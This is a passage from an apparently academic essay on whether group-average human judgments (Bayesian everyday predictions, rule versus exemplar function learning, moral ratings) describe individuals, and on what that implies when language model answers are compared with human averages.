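- **Power law.** Most films earn little and a few earn a fortune, so that P(*T*) is proportional to *T* to the power −*γ*. The prediction is *t* multiplied by 2 to the power 1 ÷ *γ*, which for films is about 1.5. A film that has earned $40 million should reach $60 million.
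- **Erlang distribution.** Reigns of pharaohs roughly follow P(*T*) ∝ *T* × exp(−*T* ÷ *β*), which has a single peak and a long tail. The prediction is *t* plus a constant, *β* × ln 2.

The students' medians were indistinguishable from these predictions for five of the eight quantities, and close for cakes, whose baking times follow no simple curve. The medians were too high for pharaohs. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, which implies a *β* of 17.9 instead of the true 9.34. Someone with that belief would predict a total reign of about 23 years for a pharaoh who has ruled for 11, but the right prediction is between 17 and 18. Bayesian predictions made with the mistaken *β* fitted the original students' predictions well. Nobody knew the true distribution of times on hold, so the researchers inferred the prior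 from the students' predictions.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people's implicit beliefs about such quantities agree closely with the statistics of the world. But their evidence was a set of medians, which describe a group rather than each person in it.

### Two memories per person

In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected guesses of an ox's weight made by visitors to a livestock show. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The accuracy of the average is weak evidence of how much any one visitor knew about oxen, because guesses that are too high and too low cancel out.

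Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a reply with the same main title, argued that the students' medians could have the same explanation. They simulated people who each know almost nothing and answer in four steps:

1. Recall *k* examples, drawn at random from the true distribution. In the main version *k* is 2.
2. Discard any example smaller than the value in the question.
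3. Answer with the smallest example that remains.
4. If none remains, answer with the value in the question plus 30%.

Suppose a third of all poems have 10 lines, a third have 20 and a third have 30, and the friend reads out line 15. Someone who remembers a 10-line poem and a 30-line poem discards the first and answers 30. Someone who remembers a 20-line poem and a 30-line poem answers 20. Someone who remembers two 10-line poems discards both and guesses 19.5. In a large group, 56% of people would answer 20, 33% would answer 30 and 11% would answer 19.5, so the median is 20. A Bayesian learner who knows the lengths of all poems gives 20 lines a probability of 60% and 30 lines a probability of 40%, so the learner's median is also 20.

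If the friend reads out line 5, the whole distribution of answers comes close to the Bayesian one:

| Length of poem | Share of two-memory people who give this answer | Probability for a learner who knows all poems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lines | 56% | 55% |
| 20 lines | 33% | 27% |
| 30 lines | 11% | 18% |

The two columns are similar because both methods favour short poems. The Bayesian learner favours them because a random line is more likely to be line 5 in a short poem than in a long one, and the two-memory people favour them because they report the length of the shortest relevant poem they remember. The similarity depends on each person remembering very few poems. With ten each, 98% would answer 10.

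With two memories per person, the simulated medians were closer to the students' medians than the Bayesian predictions were for six of the eight quantities, though most of the differences were modest. Mozer and colleagues used an error measure on which always predicting the students' average answer scores 1. The two-memory simulation scored 0.13 for poems and 0.15 for cakes, while the Bayesian learner scored 0.15 and 0.38. Neither method scored below 1 for the running times of films.

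The Bayesian learner did better for pharaohs and much better for lifespans, where its error was 0.26 and the simulated people's was 1.25. Their large error came from a single question, about a man of 96. Hardly any of them had an example of a man who had lived longer than that, so most added 30% and predicted that he would live to nearly 125. Mozer and colleagues showed that adding 3% instead would reduce the error to 0.19, and justified the change by saying that people know hardly anyone reaches such an age. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, objected that the two-memory people are supposed to lack this kind of knowledge. A person must know something about how each quantity varies to know that 30% is reasonable for a film's takings but absurd for a very old man's age.

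### What disagreement among people can show

People who rely on two memories should disagree a lot, because their memories differ. If the students had disagreed less than the simulated people, that would have been evidence against the two-memory account.

Mozer and colleagues didn't have the students' individual answers. They had only an estimate of how much each median would vary if someone repeated the experiment with new students. That variation depends on how much individuals disagree. The human medians were at least as variable as the simulated ones, so the comparison didn't rule out the account.

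This test can't show that people rely on two memories, because people who know the whole distribution may disagree just as much. If they sample their answers from the posterior, as the proof about iterated learning requires, 60% of them will say that the poem with the line 15 has 20 lines and 40% will say 30. The disagreement is evidence only against a third possibility, that all the students share one accurate prior and report its median. In that case they would all give the same answer, apart from careless mistakes.

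A group's medians can therefore fit the Bayesian curve when its members know two examples each, when they know the whole distribution and sample from it, or when they know it and report the median. If each person gives only one answer, researchers cannot tell which of these is true.

### Chains within one person

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish tested the two-memory account on individuals. Their 35 participants, from universities in Western Australia and Louisiana, each made 20 predictions about each of eight quantities, in random order. After each answer, the computer drew the next value for that quantity at random between zero and the answer, as Zhu and Griffiths later did with GPT-4. Each chain stayed with one person, whereas the Louisiana students who learned about bars had passed their answers on to one another. The researchers analysed six of the quantities. They left out waiting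 times, whose true distribution is unknown, and marriages, which differ too much between Australia and the United States.

Someone with only two memories to draw on gets stuck in such a chain. Suppose a person remembers a 10-line poem and a 30-line poem, and the chain starts at line 20. The person answers 30. The computer then draws a line between 1 and 30, perhaps line 14, and the person answers 30 again. Sooner or later the computer draws a line no higher than 10, and the person answers 10. After that the computer can draw only lines from 1 to 10, so the answer is always 10. In simulations with two memories, the last ten answers were all the same in at least 94% of chains for five of the quantities, and in 77% for film takings.

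Someone who knows the whole distribution keeps giving different answers, which tend to be higher when the value in the question is higher. Lewandowsky and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to each person's last ten answers. A slope of zero means the person's answers didn't rise with the value in the question.

| Quantity | Average slope | People with a slope of zero or less, out of 35 | Error of full knowledge | Error of two memories |
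|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings ($ million) | 0.86 | 1 | 34.6 | 125.2 |
| Poem length (lines) | 0.65 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Lifespan (years) | 0.22 | 9 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Pharaoh's reign (years) | 0.82 | 3 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Film running time (minutes) | 0.13 | 16 | 10.7 | 18.6 |
| Cake baking time (minutes) | 0.22 | 5 | 7.0 | 10.9 |

All six average slopes were significantly above zero. The 16 people with flat or falling lines for running times do not count against the Bayesian account, because it also predicts a nearly flat line for a bell-shaped prior, except at high values. The last two columns give the typical distance between the percentiles of everyone's last ten answers, pooled together, and the percentiles each account predicts. The two-memory account did slightly better than the Bayesian account for poems and lifespans, but much worse for film takings and pharaohs.

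The slopes are strong evidence that people don't answer from two fixed examples. Lewandowsky and colleagues also conclude that individuals use the correct prior, but the evidence for this is weaker, because they compared the slopes with zero rather than with the slopes that an accurate prior implies. A power-law prior implies a slope between 1 and 2, and the prior for film takings implies about 1.5. The average slope for films was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.02), and the interval for poems was 0.49 to 0.81. The fitted lines also imply that people expected a film that had earned almost nothing to end up with about $44 million, when an accurate prior would predict almost nothing. People evidently knew that a film's total depends on its takings so far, but their predictions rose less with those takings than they should have.

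Another weakness of comparing the distributions is that it pools the answers of all 35 people. Suppose three people expect men to live to about 70, 78 and 86, each with a standard deviation of 8 years. Their pooled answers have a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 10.3. If that were the true distribution, the group would look perfectly informed, although only one of the three has the right mean and all three expect too little variation. Lewandowsky and colleagues found that even the pooled answers had the wrong spread for pharaohs and film takings, and that their shape seemed to differ from the true one for running times and cakes.

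They also concede that their experiment can't separate what people know from how they turn it into an answer. A variant of the two-memory account passes all their tests. A person might have a large store of examples, recall a few new ones for each question, discard those that are too small and choose among the rest, with a preference for smaller ones. With the right strength of preference, this comes close to sampling from the posterior. People could then think of only a few examples at a time, as Mozer and colleagues proposed, and the proposal's only mistake would be that the examples are always the same.

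### When the learners in a chain differ

Each of these chains stayed with one person, so different people's expectations mix only when the researcher pools the results. A chain that runs from person to person mixes them during the experiment, and the proof that chains reveal the prior assumes that everyone has the same prior.

In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017) simulated chains of learners, half of whom lean weakly towards a grammatical rule in an invented language and half of whom lean strongly against it. Each learner hears ten sentences in the language, some of which follow the rule, and then produces ten for the next learner.

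The simulation describes each learner's prior with a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to express beliefs about a proportion. A learner with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior behaves like someone who has already heard *a* sentences that follow the rule and *b* that break it, and so expects a share *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of new sentences to follow it. The weak learners have a Beta(2, 1) prior and expect 67%, while the strong learners have a Beta(1, 10) prior and expect 9%. The average of these two expectations is 38%.

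If *x* of the ten sentences a learner hears follow the rule, the share of the learner's own sentences that follow it will on average be

(*a* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 10)

After hearing five such sentences, a weak learner produces 7 ÷ 13, or 54%, and a strong learner 6 ÷ 21, or 29%. In the long run, the average share *p* must reproduce itself from one learner to the next. Since half the learners are of each kind,

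*p* = ½ × (2 + 10*p*) ÷ 13 + ½ × (1 + 10*p*) ÷ 21

The solution is 27%, which is also what Navarro and colleagues found in 100,000 simulated chains. A researcher who took this for the average prior would underestimate it by 11 percentage points. Looking at each kind of learner separately doesn't recover their priors either. In these chains, the weak learners follow the rule 36% of the time, far below their prior of 67%, and the strong learners follow it 17.5% of the time, about twice their prior of 9%.

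The strong learners dominate because they barely listen. Of the 21 sentences behind a strong learner's answer, 11 come from the prior, or 52%. For a weak learner it is 3 out of 13, or 23%. Rearranging the equation shows that the chain weights each learner's expectation by this percentage:

(0.52 × 9% + 0.23 × 67%) ÷ (0.52 + 0.23) ≈ 27%

Giving the learners more data makes the problem worse. If each one heard and produced 100 sentences, the prior's share of an answer would fall to 10% for strong learners and 3% for weak ones. The strong learners' expectation would then count more than three times as much as the weak learners', up from a little over twice, and the chain would settle at 22%.

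*When extremists win* (2018), a longer paper, describes a more lopsided population, in which 95% of learners have no leaning and 5% are almost certain that the rule always applies. The average prior is 52%, yet the chain ends up following the rule almost 80% of the time. When the learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, the chain ends up following the rule almost all the time.

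Differences between learners don't always shift a chain's average. In simulations by Navarro and colleagues, the average did not change when learners with strong opinions on one side balanced those on the other. But the researchers couldn't always predict the effect of mixing learners. When they mixed learners who sort objects into two groups in different ways, the chain largely preserved their differing preferences for keeping similar objects together, but almost erased their differing preferences about group sizes. For the grammatical rule, the formula gives the chain's average exactly, but it requires knowing everyone's prior, and researchers run chains because they don't know those priors.

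Most of the chains of Louisiana students ended with a rising straight line. They could have ended that way even if only a minority of students had been nearly certain that quantities rise together and the rest had been easily led. Only the earlier experiments on learning speed suggest that a preference for rising lines is common.

### A prime minister and a drunken friend

Navarro and colleagues also tested the effect with real people who knew very different amounts. Before the 2016 Australian election, they asked students in Sydney and online workers in the United States who would be prime minister afterwards. The options were the leaders of the two main parties, Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, and two retired prime ministers, John Howard of Australia and Gordon Brown of the United Kingdom.

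Eighty people divided 100% among the four names, which measured their priors directly. The Australians gave Turnbull 47% and Shorten 35%. The Americans split it almost evenly, with 28% for Turnbull, 21% for Shorten, 29% for Howard and 23% for Brown. Another 320 people imagined that a friend in a bar, who follows Australian politics closely but has had several drinks, recommended one of the names. Of the Americans, 60% took the advice. The Australians mostly ignored it, and 58% of their answers were Turnbull.

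The researchers then assembled chains on a computer. They took one person's answer, treated it as the friend's advice, and randomly picked someone who had received that advice. Running the chains live would have made little difference, because each answer depended only on the advice and what the person already knew.

In chains of Americans alone, 42% of the answers were Brown and 30% were Turnbull. Turnbull became the most common answer once Australians made up between 10% and 20% of a chain. In chains that were 90% Australian, the Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time and Brown only 24%, so anyone who saw only those chains would have thought the Americans were quite knowledgeable.

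Restricting the chains to Americans was not enough to make them agree with the direct measurement. Brown got 42% in those chains, compared with 23% when the researchers asked Americans directly. Only 38 Americans answered the direct question, so chance may explain some of the gap. Navarro and colleagues suggest that Brown's name was familiar.

### Which person could a model resemble?

A language model whose answers followed the students' median curve could resemble someone who knows the whole distribution, or someone who recalls a few examples for each question. It might also resemble none of the students. A model learns from text by many authors, so their errors may cancel out, much as the errors of Galton's visitors did in his average. GPT-4's answers about pharaohs were more accurate than people's, which would fit this explanation, but GPT-4 may also have been trained on more text about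 ancient Egypt than most undergraduates have read.

Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's priors for everyday quantities with the results of Lewandowsky and colleagues, which pooled the answers of 35 people. A pool has at least as much variance as its members have on average, because it includes the differences between them. A model that matched a typical member perfectly would therefore often look too narrow compared with the pool. GPT-4's priors did often vary less than the human ones. If the model was sampling, which Cui and Yu give reason to doubt, these narrower priors could make it more like an individual than a perfect match to the pool would have.

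The process is easier to investigate in a model than in a person. A model given a fresh prompt has no memory of its earlier answers, so a researcher can ask about a man of every age from 1 to 100, as often as necessary, and plot the answers. The rule that predicts 78 for men under 60 and 88 for everyone else would appear in the plot as a single step, though it would pass a test that only checks whether predictions rise with age. Lewandowsky and colleagues saw no such jumps in the individual curves they inspected, so a model with steps would differ from those people even if its median answers were close to theirs.

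These differences matter most for unusual questions, such as the one about the 96-year-old man, but they could matter for moral judgments too. Suppose half of all people judge switching off the robot dog by thinking of a neighbour who drugged a real dog, and rate it −3, while the other half think of someone who silenced a car alarm, and rate it +1. The average is −1, and a model that answers −1 matches it exactly. Now suppose the robot dog belongs to a widower who talks to it every evening. The people who thought of the car alarm may change their minds completely, while the others already disapproved. The new average depends on how many people were thinking of car alarms, which can't be inferred from the model's −1.

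## Averages that describe no individual

People can give the same answers to every familiar question and still disagree about a new one. When people learn a function from examples, as the Louisiana students did with the bars, they may disagree only on questions outside the range of the examples.

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, had 108 students predict how strongly various doses of an unknown substance would arouse a person. Doses ranged from 0 to 100, but for the first 200 trials the students saw only doses between 30 and 70 and were told the right answer after each prediction. They then made predictions across the whole range without feedback. The correct answers followed a straight line for a third of the students, an exponential curve for another third, and an arch that peaked at 50 for the rest.

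Everyone who learned the line or the exponential curve extended it in the same direction as the group's average. Of the 36 students who learned the arch, 29 continued it downwards at both ends and five only at the low end. The other two didn't continue it, and answered new doses with values they had learned in training. DeLosh and colleagues point out that nobody could have spotted these differences from the students' answers in training or to new doses between 30 and 70.

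### One V and three ways to continue it

McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, proposed that some people are *exemplar learners*, who memorize the examples, and others are *rule learners*, who look for the regularity behind them. They sorted people by how each person extended a V-shaped function.

Fadler (2012), in *Individual Differences in Function Learning*, repeated the experiment under McDaniel's supervision. Participants imagined working for NASA and studying an organism from Mars that absorbs one element, Zebon, and releases another, Beros. A bar on the screen showed the amount of Zebon, the participant set a second bar to predict the amount of Beros, and a third bar then showed the correct amount. Training used each odd number from 81 to 119 ten times. The test added new values inside that range and beyond both ends.

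The exact formula appears in another replication, by Seow and Anderson, in *Discontinuities in function learning*:

Beros = 229.2 − 2.197 × Zebon, if Zebon is below 100

Beros = 2.197 × Zebon − 210, if Zebon is 100 or more

In training, the correct answer is therefore about 12 near the middle of the range and 51 at either end. What will people predict for 140 units of Zebon, well outside that range?

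A rule learner who has worked out the V calculates 2.197 × 140 − 210, or about 98. An exemplar learner remembers nothing above 119, so answers 51, the value that went with 119. A few people find a different rule. They continue the V as a zigzag that turns every 20 units, so Beros rises between 100 and 120 and falls again between 120 and 140. Their answer is about 10. The zigzag fits the training examples exactly as well as the V does, so only a person's inductive bias can favour one over the other.

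Fadler could classify 71 of her students, 37 as rule learners, including five who zigzagged, and 34 as exemplar learners. On new values inside the training range, the rule learners missed by 2.6 units on average and the exemplar learners by 5.0. Beyond that range, the gap between the groups grew from about 2.5 units to 23. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, Herzog and Goldwater (2025) found a different mixture among 71 online workers, of whom 16 followed the V, 12 followed the zigzag and 43 were exemplar learners.

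### What an answer of 75 matches

If half of a group answers 98 and half answers 51, the average is about 75. A model that also answers 75 matches the average, but it doesn't generalize the way either half does.

The average also depends on who is in the group. *Learning Introductory Biology*, a study of university students that used an upside-down V, reports 46 rule learners and 21 exemplar learners. The table shows what each sample's average at 140 would be if everyone had learned the upright V and followed their type perfectly.

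| Group | V | Zigzag | Exemplar | Average answer at 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | half | none | half | 75 |
| Fadler's students | 32 | 5 | 34 | 69 |
| Herzog and Goldwater's online workers | 16 | 12 | 43 | 55 |
| Biology students | 46 | not counted | 21 | 83 |

Participants of each type give the same answers in every row, so the averages range from 55 to 83 only because the mix of participants differs. A model that matched the average of one sample would miss the others. In the third row, the average is close to the exemplar learners' 51 only because the zigzag and V answers largely cancel out. The 28 rule learners in that row would average 60, although each would answer either 98 or 10.

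A researcher could not tell from this mixture's averages alone that something was wrong. Above 119, the rule learners' answers lie on a rising line and the exemplar learners' on a flat one, so the average of an even mixture is also a straight line, half as steep as the correct one. A single cautious person who expected Beros to keep rising, but more slowly, could produce the same line. Such people may well exist. In a study by DeLosh and colleagues, students who learned a straight line underestimated it on average outside the training range, and all of them extrapolated in the direction of that average. A researcher would need the individual answers to tell whether a shallow line comes from cautious people or from a mixture.

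The compromise answer scores well on squared error. In the even mixture, a model that answers 75 has an average squared error of about 530, while a model that answers 98, or one that answers 51, has twice that. But if a researcher counts a prediction as correct when it falls within 10 units of the person's own answer, the model that answers 75 is never correct and the other two are correct half the time.

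### How far to trust the types

Real learners don't divide as cleanly as the idealized ones. *Learning Introductory Biology* reports that the errors in the 2014 study formed two separate peaks, which suggests that the researchers weren't just cutting one continuous range in half. But when Fadler had two raters sort her students by the look of their answers and set aside every unclear case, 38 rule learners and only 13 exemplar learners remained. About 20 people fitted neither description, and some of them may have extended the V only part of the way, so it would be too strong to claim that no one would ever answer 75.

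Many people also never learn the function well enough for researchers to classify their learning strategy. Seow and Anderson set aside 88 of their 155 biology students and 31 of their 59 online workers on these grounds. These people's answers to new values are little evidence of how they would have answered if they had learned the function better. Excluding them makes sense in a study of learning strategies, but an average over all participants would include them.

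If the types reflect something lasting about people, they should show up in other tasks. McDaniel and colleagues tested this with two kinds of category. In the first task, which Fadler describes in more detail, people learned to sort imaginary animals and then sorted copies that each differed from the original in one feature. For half of the copies, that difference changed the category. People who had been exemplar learners on the V tended to put a copy in the same category as its original, even when it belonged in the other one. Rule learners did about equally well on both kinds of copy. The second task used descriptions of strange machines, which had features that made sense together in one category but not in the other (wheels for travelling in water, for example). Only the rule learners did well at sorting new machines.

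Herzog and Goldwater tried a larger set of tasks on 96 online workers. How people extended the V correlated between .24 and .40 with their strategies in four other tasks, such as sorting pairs of shapes or matching objects in two pictures. These correlations are modest. If each of two tasks split people in half, a correlation of .40 would put about 63% of them in the same half both times, compared with 50% by chance. People do have a tendency, but it poorly predicts what any one of them will do next.

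Differences in memory seem to explain little of why some people learn the rule and others learn exemplars, so exemplar learners would not necessarily find the rule if they could keep more examples in mind. McDaniel and colleagues found that rule learners had greater *working memory capacity*, the ability to hold information in mind while working on something else, as measured by a test in which people remember letters while checking sums. But the link was small. According to *Learning Introductory Biology*, working memory and a test of abstract reasoning together accounted for 10.4% of the variance in learner type. Herzog and Goldwater found practically no relation between general measures of strategy and working memory, with a correlation of .029, although they are less sure that there is none at all.

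A more serious doubt is whether people who answer like exemplar learners lack the rule. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, had 511 people predict the size of bacterial cultures that shrank faster and faster, and also pick the right curve from six pictures. More than a third of the people whose predictions would have marked them as exemplar learners chose the curve with the correct shape and steepness. A second experiment indicated that lucky guessing did not explain the result. So some people who answer like exemplar learners have understood the rule but don't apply it, or apply it badly.

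This has limited importance for predicting answers, since the goal is to predict what people answer, and a person who understands the V may still answer 51. But it suggests that the size of each group depends on how a researcher asks the question. A model could match the average when people type numbers but not when they choose between pictures.

The biology students showed the same pattern on ordinary exams. Their instructors wrote some questions that closely followed the lessons and others that required students to apply the material to an unfamiliar situation. After adjustment for college entrance exam scores, rule learners got 83% of the familiar questions right and exemplar learners got 81%. On the unfamiliar questions, the figures were 82% and 68%, a gap that an exam with only familiar questions would have missed.

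### When an average keeps its shape

Averaging does no harm to the shape of some curves. If each person's answers follow a straight line, *a* + *bx*, with a starting level *a* and a slope *b* of their own, then the group's average at every *x* is

(average of *a*) + (average of *b*) × *x*

If each person's judgments follow a straight line, their average is also a straight line, and its level and slope are the averages of the individual ones. The same holds for any curve that is a sum of fixed terms whose weights vary from person to person, such as the quadratic *a* + *bx* + *cx*². Even then, the average describes a typical person only if the individual weights cluster around their averages. If half of a group expects a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −2, the average line is flat, though nobody in the group expects a flat line.

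With other curves, the average can have a shape that no individual has. Imagine ten people who each miss by 40 units until they suddenly see the rule, and by 5 units from then on. One sees it in the first block of training, one in the second, and so on up to the tenth. The group's average error falls by 3.5 units from each block to the next. Someone who plotted only the averages would conclude that people learn the rule gradually, even though each person learned it suddenly.

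Some people seem to learn the V this way. Seow and Anderson looked for sudden drops in each participant's errors and found them in seven of the 28 people who learned the function. They then fitted three standard models of function learning, all of which learn gradually, to each participant separately. None of the simulated learners showed a sudden drop. A gradual curve may describe the other 21 people well enough, since they showed no clear drop, but it's wrong for the seven, and an average over all 28 would hide their sudden drops.

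Averaging Ana and Ben's beliefs about the bus route failed for a similar reason. Under Bayes' rule, an updated belief is not a linear function of the prior.

### Nobody is average at everything

Few people are close to average on many questions at once, even though many are close to average on a single question.

To compare different traits, researchers *standardize* them, which means measuring each person's distance from the average in standard deviations. The average person then scores 0 on every trait. Take *d* standardized traits, and call one person's scores *z*₁ to *z*_d. By the same rule that gives the length of a diagonal, the person's distance from the average profile is

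√(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + … + *z*_d²)

The square of a standardized score averages 1, so the sum under the root averages *d*, and a typical person lies about √*d* from the average profile. That distance is one standard deviation for one trait and ten for 100 traits.

The chance of being near the average on every trait falls even more quickly as the number of traits grows. If a trait follows a bell curve, 38% of people lie within half a standard deviation of its average. For two independent traits, 15% of people are that close on both. For five, under 1% are that close on all of them, and for ten, about one person in 15,000 is.

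Xiao and colleagues needed 18 dimensions to capture most of the variation in how people assign ownership. With each dimension standardized, if people's positions were independent across dimensions and followed bell curves, a typical person would lie about 4.2 units from the average profile, and 95% of people would lie between 2.9 and 5.6 units from it. Practically nobody would be within 1 unit. Two people chosen at random would typically be about 6 units apart, because the squared distance between them averages twice the number of dimensions, or 36. So, as with single answers, the average would still be closer to most people than they are to one another.

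Real traits usually overlap, which makes people who are near the average on everything less rare. The squared distance still averages *d*, but it varies more from person to person. On each of the four tasks for which Herzog and Goldwater sorted people into two types, exemplar learners were the majority (61%, 56%, 75% and 63%). If the tasks were unrelated, only about 16% of people would be in the majority on all four. The correlations between the tasks were mostly positive but modest, so the true share is probably somewhat higher, though still a minority.

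### When a compromise makes sense

For some quantities, an average is a good compromise even if nobody holds that exact view. If five people who share an office want it at 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees, then 21 degrees suits one of them perfectly and is within two degrees of what the others want. The compromise works because their answers cluster around a single value and a small departure from someone's preferred temperature does little harm.

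If half of a group wants to meet at nine in the morning, before their shifts, and the other half at seven in the evening, after theirs, the average preferred time is two in the afternoon, when all of them are at work.

The Martian organism lies between these cases, because an answer of 75 can be a guess about the organism or a prediction of what the next participant will say. It is a reasonable guess about the organism for someone who can't tell which rule is right. If the V is correct and the true value is 98, the people in the even mixture have an average squared error of about 1,060, while their average answer has a squared error of about 530. The figures are the same if the true value is 51. Even if the zigzag is correct and the true value is 10, the average answer does better, with a squared error of about 4,200 compared with 4,730. This is because the squared error of an average can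 never exceed the average squared error of the people in it. But someone predicting the next participant's answer should expect 98 or 51 rather than 75.

When people have to put an item in one of two categories, they can't give an answer in between. Little and McDaniel (2014), in *Individual differences in category learning*, studied whether people memorize the members of a category or work out a rule. In an example from *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of research on learning, people study invented names for animals, such as *blasimark*, and for plants, such as *spaksvot*, and then have to classify *blasimart*. All the animal names end in *k* and all the plant names end in *t*. Memorizers tend to call *blasimart* an animal because it looks like *blasimark*, while the rule makes it a plant.

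If people split evenly, no single answer lies halfway between them. A model that chose at random could reproduce the split over many runs, but not the consistency of each person's answers. If it flipped a coin for each of four words like *blasimart*, it would follow one strategy or the other throughout only one time in eight, and otherwise would sort the words in a way that neither strategy produces.

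The same difficulty arises when someone has to turn a rating into a decision. Suppose 60% of people rate switching off the robot dog +1, because they find it a harmless way to get some sleep, and 40% rate it −4. The average is −1. A model that matches this average and must say yes or no to whether Person X did something wrong would naturally say yes, but most people would disagree.

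## From tested items to a new case

The argument's fourth premise is that a shared prior gives shared answers on new cases, but two learners must also agree about what each hypothesis implies. Suppose Cara, like Ana, starts out 90% sure that the bus route is good, but believes that good routes are late on only 5% of days, while Ana believes they are late on 20%. After one late bus, Cara puts the chance of a bad route at 64% and Ana puts it at 31%.

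Whether a model's agreement with people carries over to a new case is therefore a matter for experiments, and the results depend on how the new case relates to the tested ones:

- A *pool item* comes from the same source as the tested items. A researcher who picked 30 scenarios at random from a large collection could pick a 31st.
- A *reworded item* is a familiar item with a small change of wording that changes its meaning, such as a trap set for rats instead of stray cats.
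- An *outside case* lies beyond the range of the tested items, as 140 units of Zebon lay beyond the range in which people had learned the V.

With Zebon, 140 is clearly outside a range that ends at 119. The robot dog case is harder to classify because it could be another quarrel between neighbours, a rewording of an item about a real dog, or the first case about a machine that people treat as a pet.

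Even a new item from the same pool usually falls outside the tested range on some feature. Suppose 30 items have been tested, and items vary independently on 18 features. A 31st item has a 2 in 31 chance of being the highest or lowest so far on any given feature, so it falls within the range of the first 30 on all 18 only about 30% of the time. This doesn't matter if the unusual feature is irrelevant, but nobody has a list of the relevant features.

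### The expected miss for a pool item

For pool items, we can calculate how far off the model will be. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the item means, *t* the standard deviation of the model's answers across items, and *r* the correlation between the two. A researcher can correct the model's answers by multiplying them all by a number *b* and adding a constant that makes the two averages agree. The algebra that gave the error of digital twins, applied to items instead of people, then gives

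average squared error = *s*² + *b*²*t*² − 2*brst*

The error is smallest when *b* equals *r* × *s* ÷ *t*, which leaves *s*² × (1 − *r*²). The square root of this is the typical distance between the corrected prediction and the true item mean:

expected miss = *s* × √(1 − *r*²)

The table assumes a scale from 0 to 100 and item means with a standard deviation of 15 points. The last column also assumes that the misses follow a bell curve.

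| Correlation | Expected miss | 95% of misses are within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no use of the model) | 15 | 29 |
| .774 (twins in the Megastudy) | 9.5 | 19 |
| .95 | 4.7 | 9 |
| .99 | 2.1 | 4 |

The .95 is also a real figure. Schröder and colleagues report that an earlier team found this correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and human ratings of 464 moral scenarios. A correlation of .774 reduces the expected error by only 37% compared with predicting the overall average rating for every item. Halving the error requires a correlation of .87.

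The formula holds only if the new item is drawn from the pool in the same way as the tested ones and someone corrects the model's answer. A high correlation doesn't remove the need for correction, because the model's answers may still be too high or too spread out. For the 30 moral sentences, the item means have a standard deviation of 2.9 points on the scale from −4 to +4, so the formula gives an expected miss of 0.4 points. That figure assumes a researcher multiplies GPT-4o-mini's ratings by 0.76, because they are too extreme, and adds 0.19. A member of the public who asks about the robot dog gets an uncorrected answer, and the typical miss without the correction is 1.0 points.

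Grizzard and colleagues found similar gaps in a larger test, summarized in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). They compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the model's rating clearly differed from the human one in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

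One model used nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. A linear correction can shrink a stretched scale, but it can't separate two situations that the model scored the same.

It also cannot remove an error that differs between the groups a researcher wants to compare. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes an education experiment in which eight models scored students' essays in place of human graders. The estimated benefit of the lessons ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model. The scores that correlated best with the human scores, at .73, produced a modest estimate. The model that produced the largest estimate had a correlation of .65.

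### Agreement on categories and on single items

Anyone can make a stricter check of the .99 for the 30 moral sentences, because Schröder and colleagues published all the averages. Sixteen of the acts are good and 14 are bad. A program that could only tell good from bad, and gave one fixed rating to every good act and another to every bad act, would also have a correlation of .99 with the item means. Among the 14 bad acts alone, GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people is .56. Among the 16 good acts, it is about −.1. (The human averages for the good acts all lie between 2.4 and 3.4, so there is little variation to predict.)

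The .99 is therefore strong evidence that the model will rate a new good deed above a new crime, but hardly any evidence that it will put two good deeds in the right order.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared people with models both by category and by item. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with one blank and two possible ways to fill it. For example, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The scenarios fell into 11 categories, each in two formats, one with the outcome missing and the other with the cause missing.

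People chose the right option 71% of the time. Their accuracy by category ranged from 92% when an action has its usual result to 58% for compass directions of nearby objects such as paintings. Across the 22 combinations of category and format, human accuracy had a correlation of .89 with how strongly the best-fitting model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, favoured the right answer. Agreement on individual items within categories was only moderate.

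A correlation usually rises when a researcher averages over items first. Suppose a third of the variance in difficulty comes from the category, which affects people and the model alike, and the other two thirds come from peculiarities of each item that affect people and the model in unrelated ways. The correlation across single items is then .33. If each category has ten items, averaging cuts the unrelated part to a tenth of its size, and the correlation across categories becomes

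0.333 ÷ (0.333 + 0.067) = .83

A new case is a single item, so the lower figure applies to it. If we know only that the same categories are hard for a model and for people, we can say little about whether its answer about the robot dog will match theirs.

### Systems that agree on the tests and differ elsewhere

Many systems can fit the same tested items equally well but give different answers to other items. Machine-learning researchers call this *underspecification*. The V and the zigzag were an example, since both rules fitted every training value.

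For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT, a Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 versions differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the examples. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers also tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. On pairs of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, a difference that the ordinary test did not reveal.

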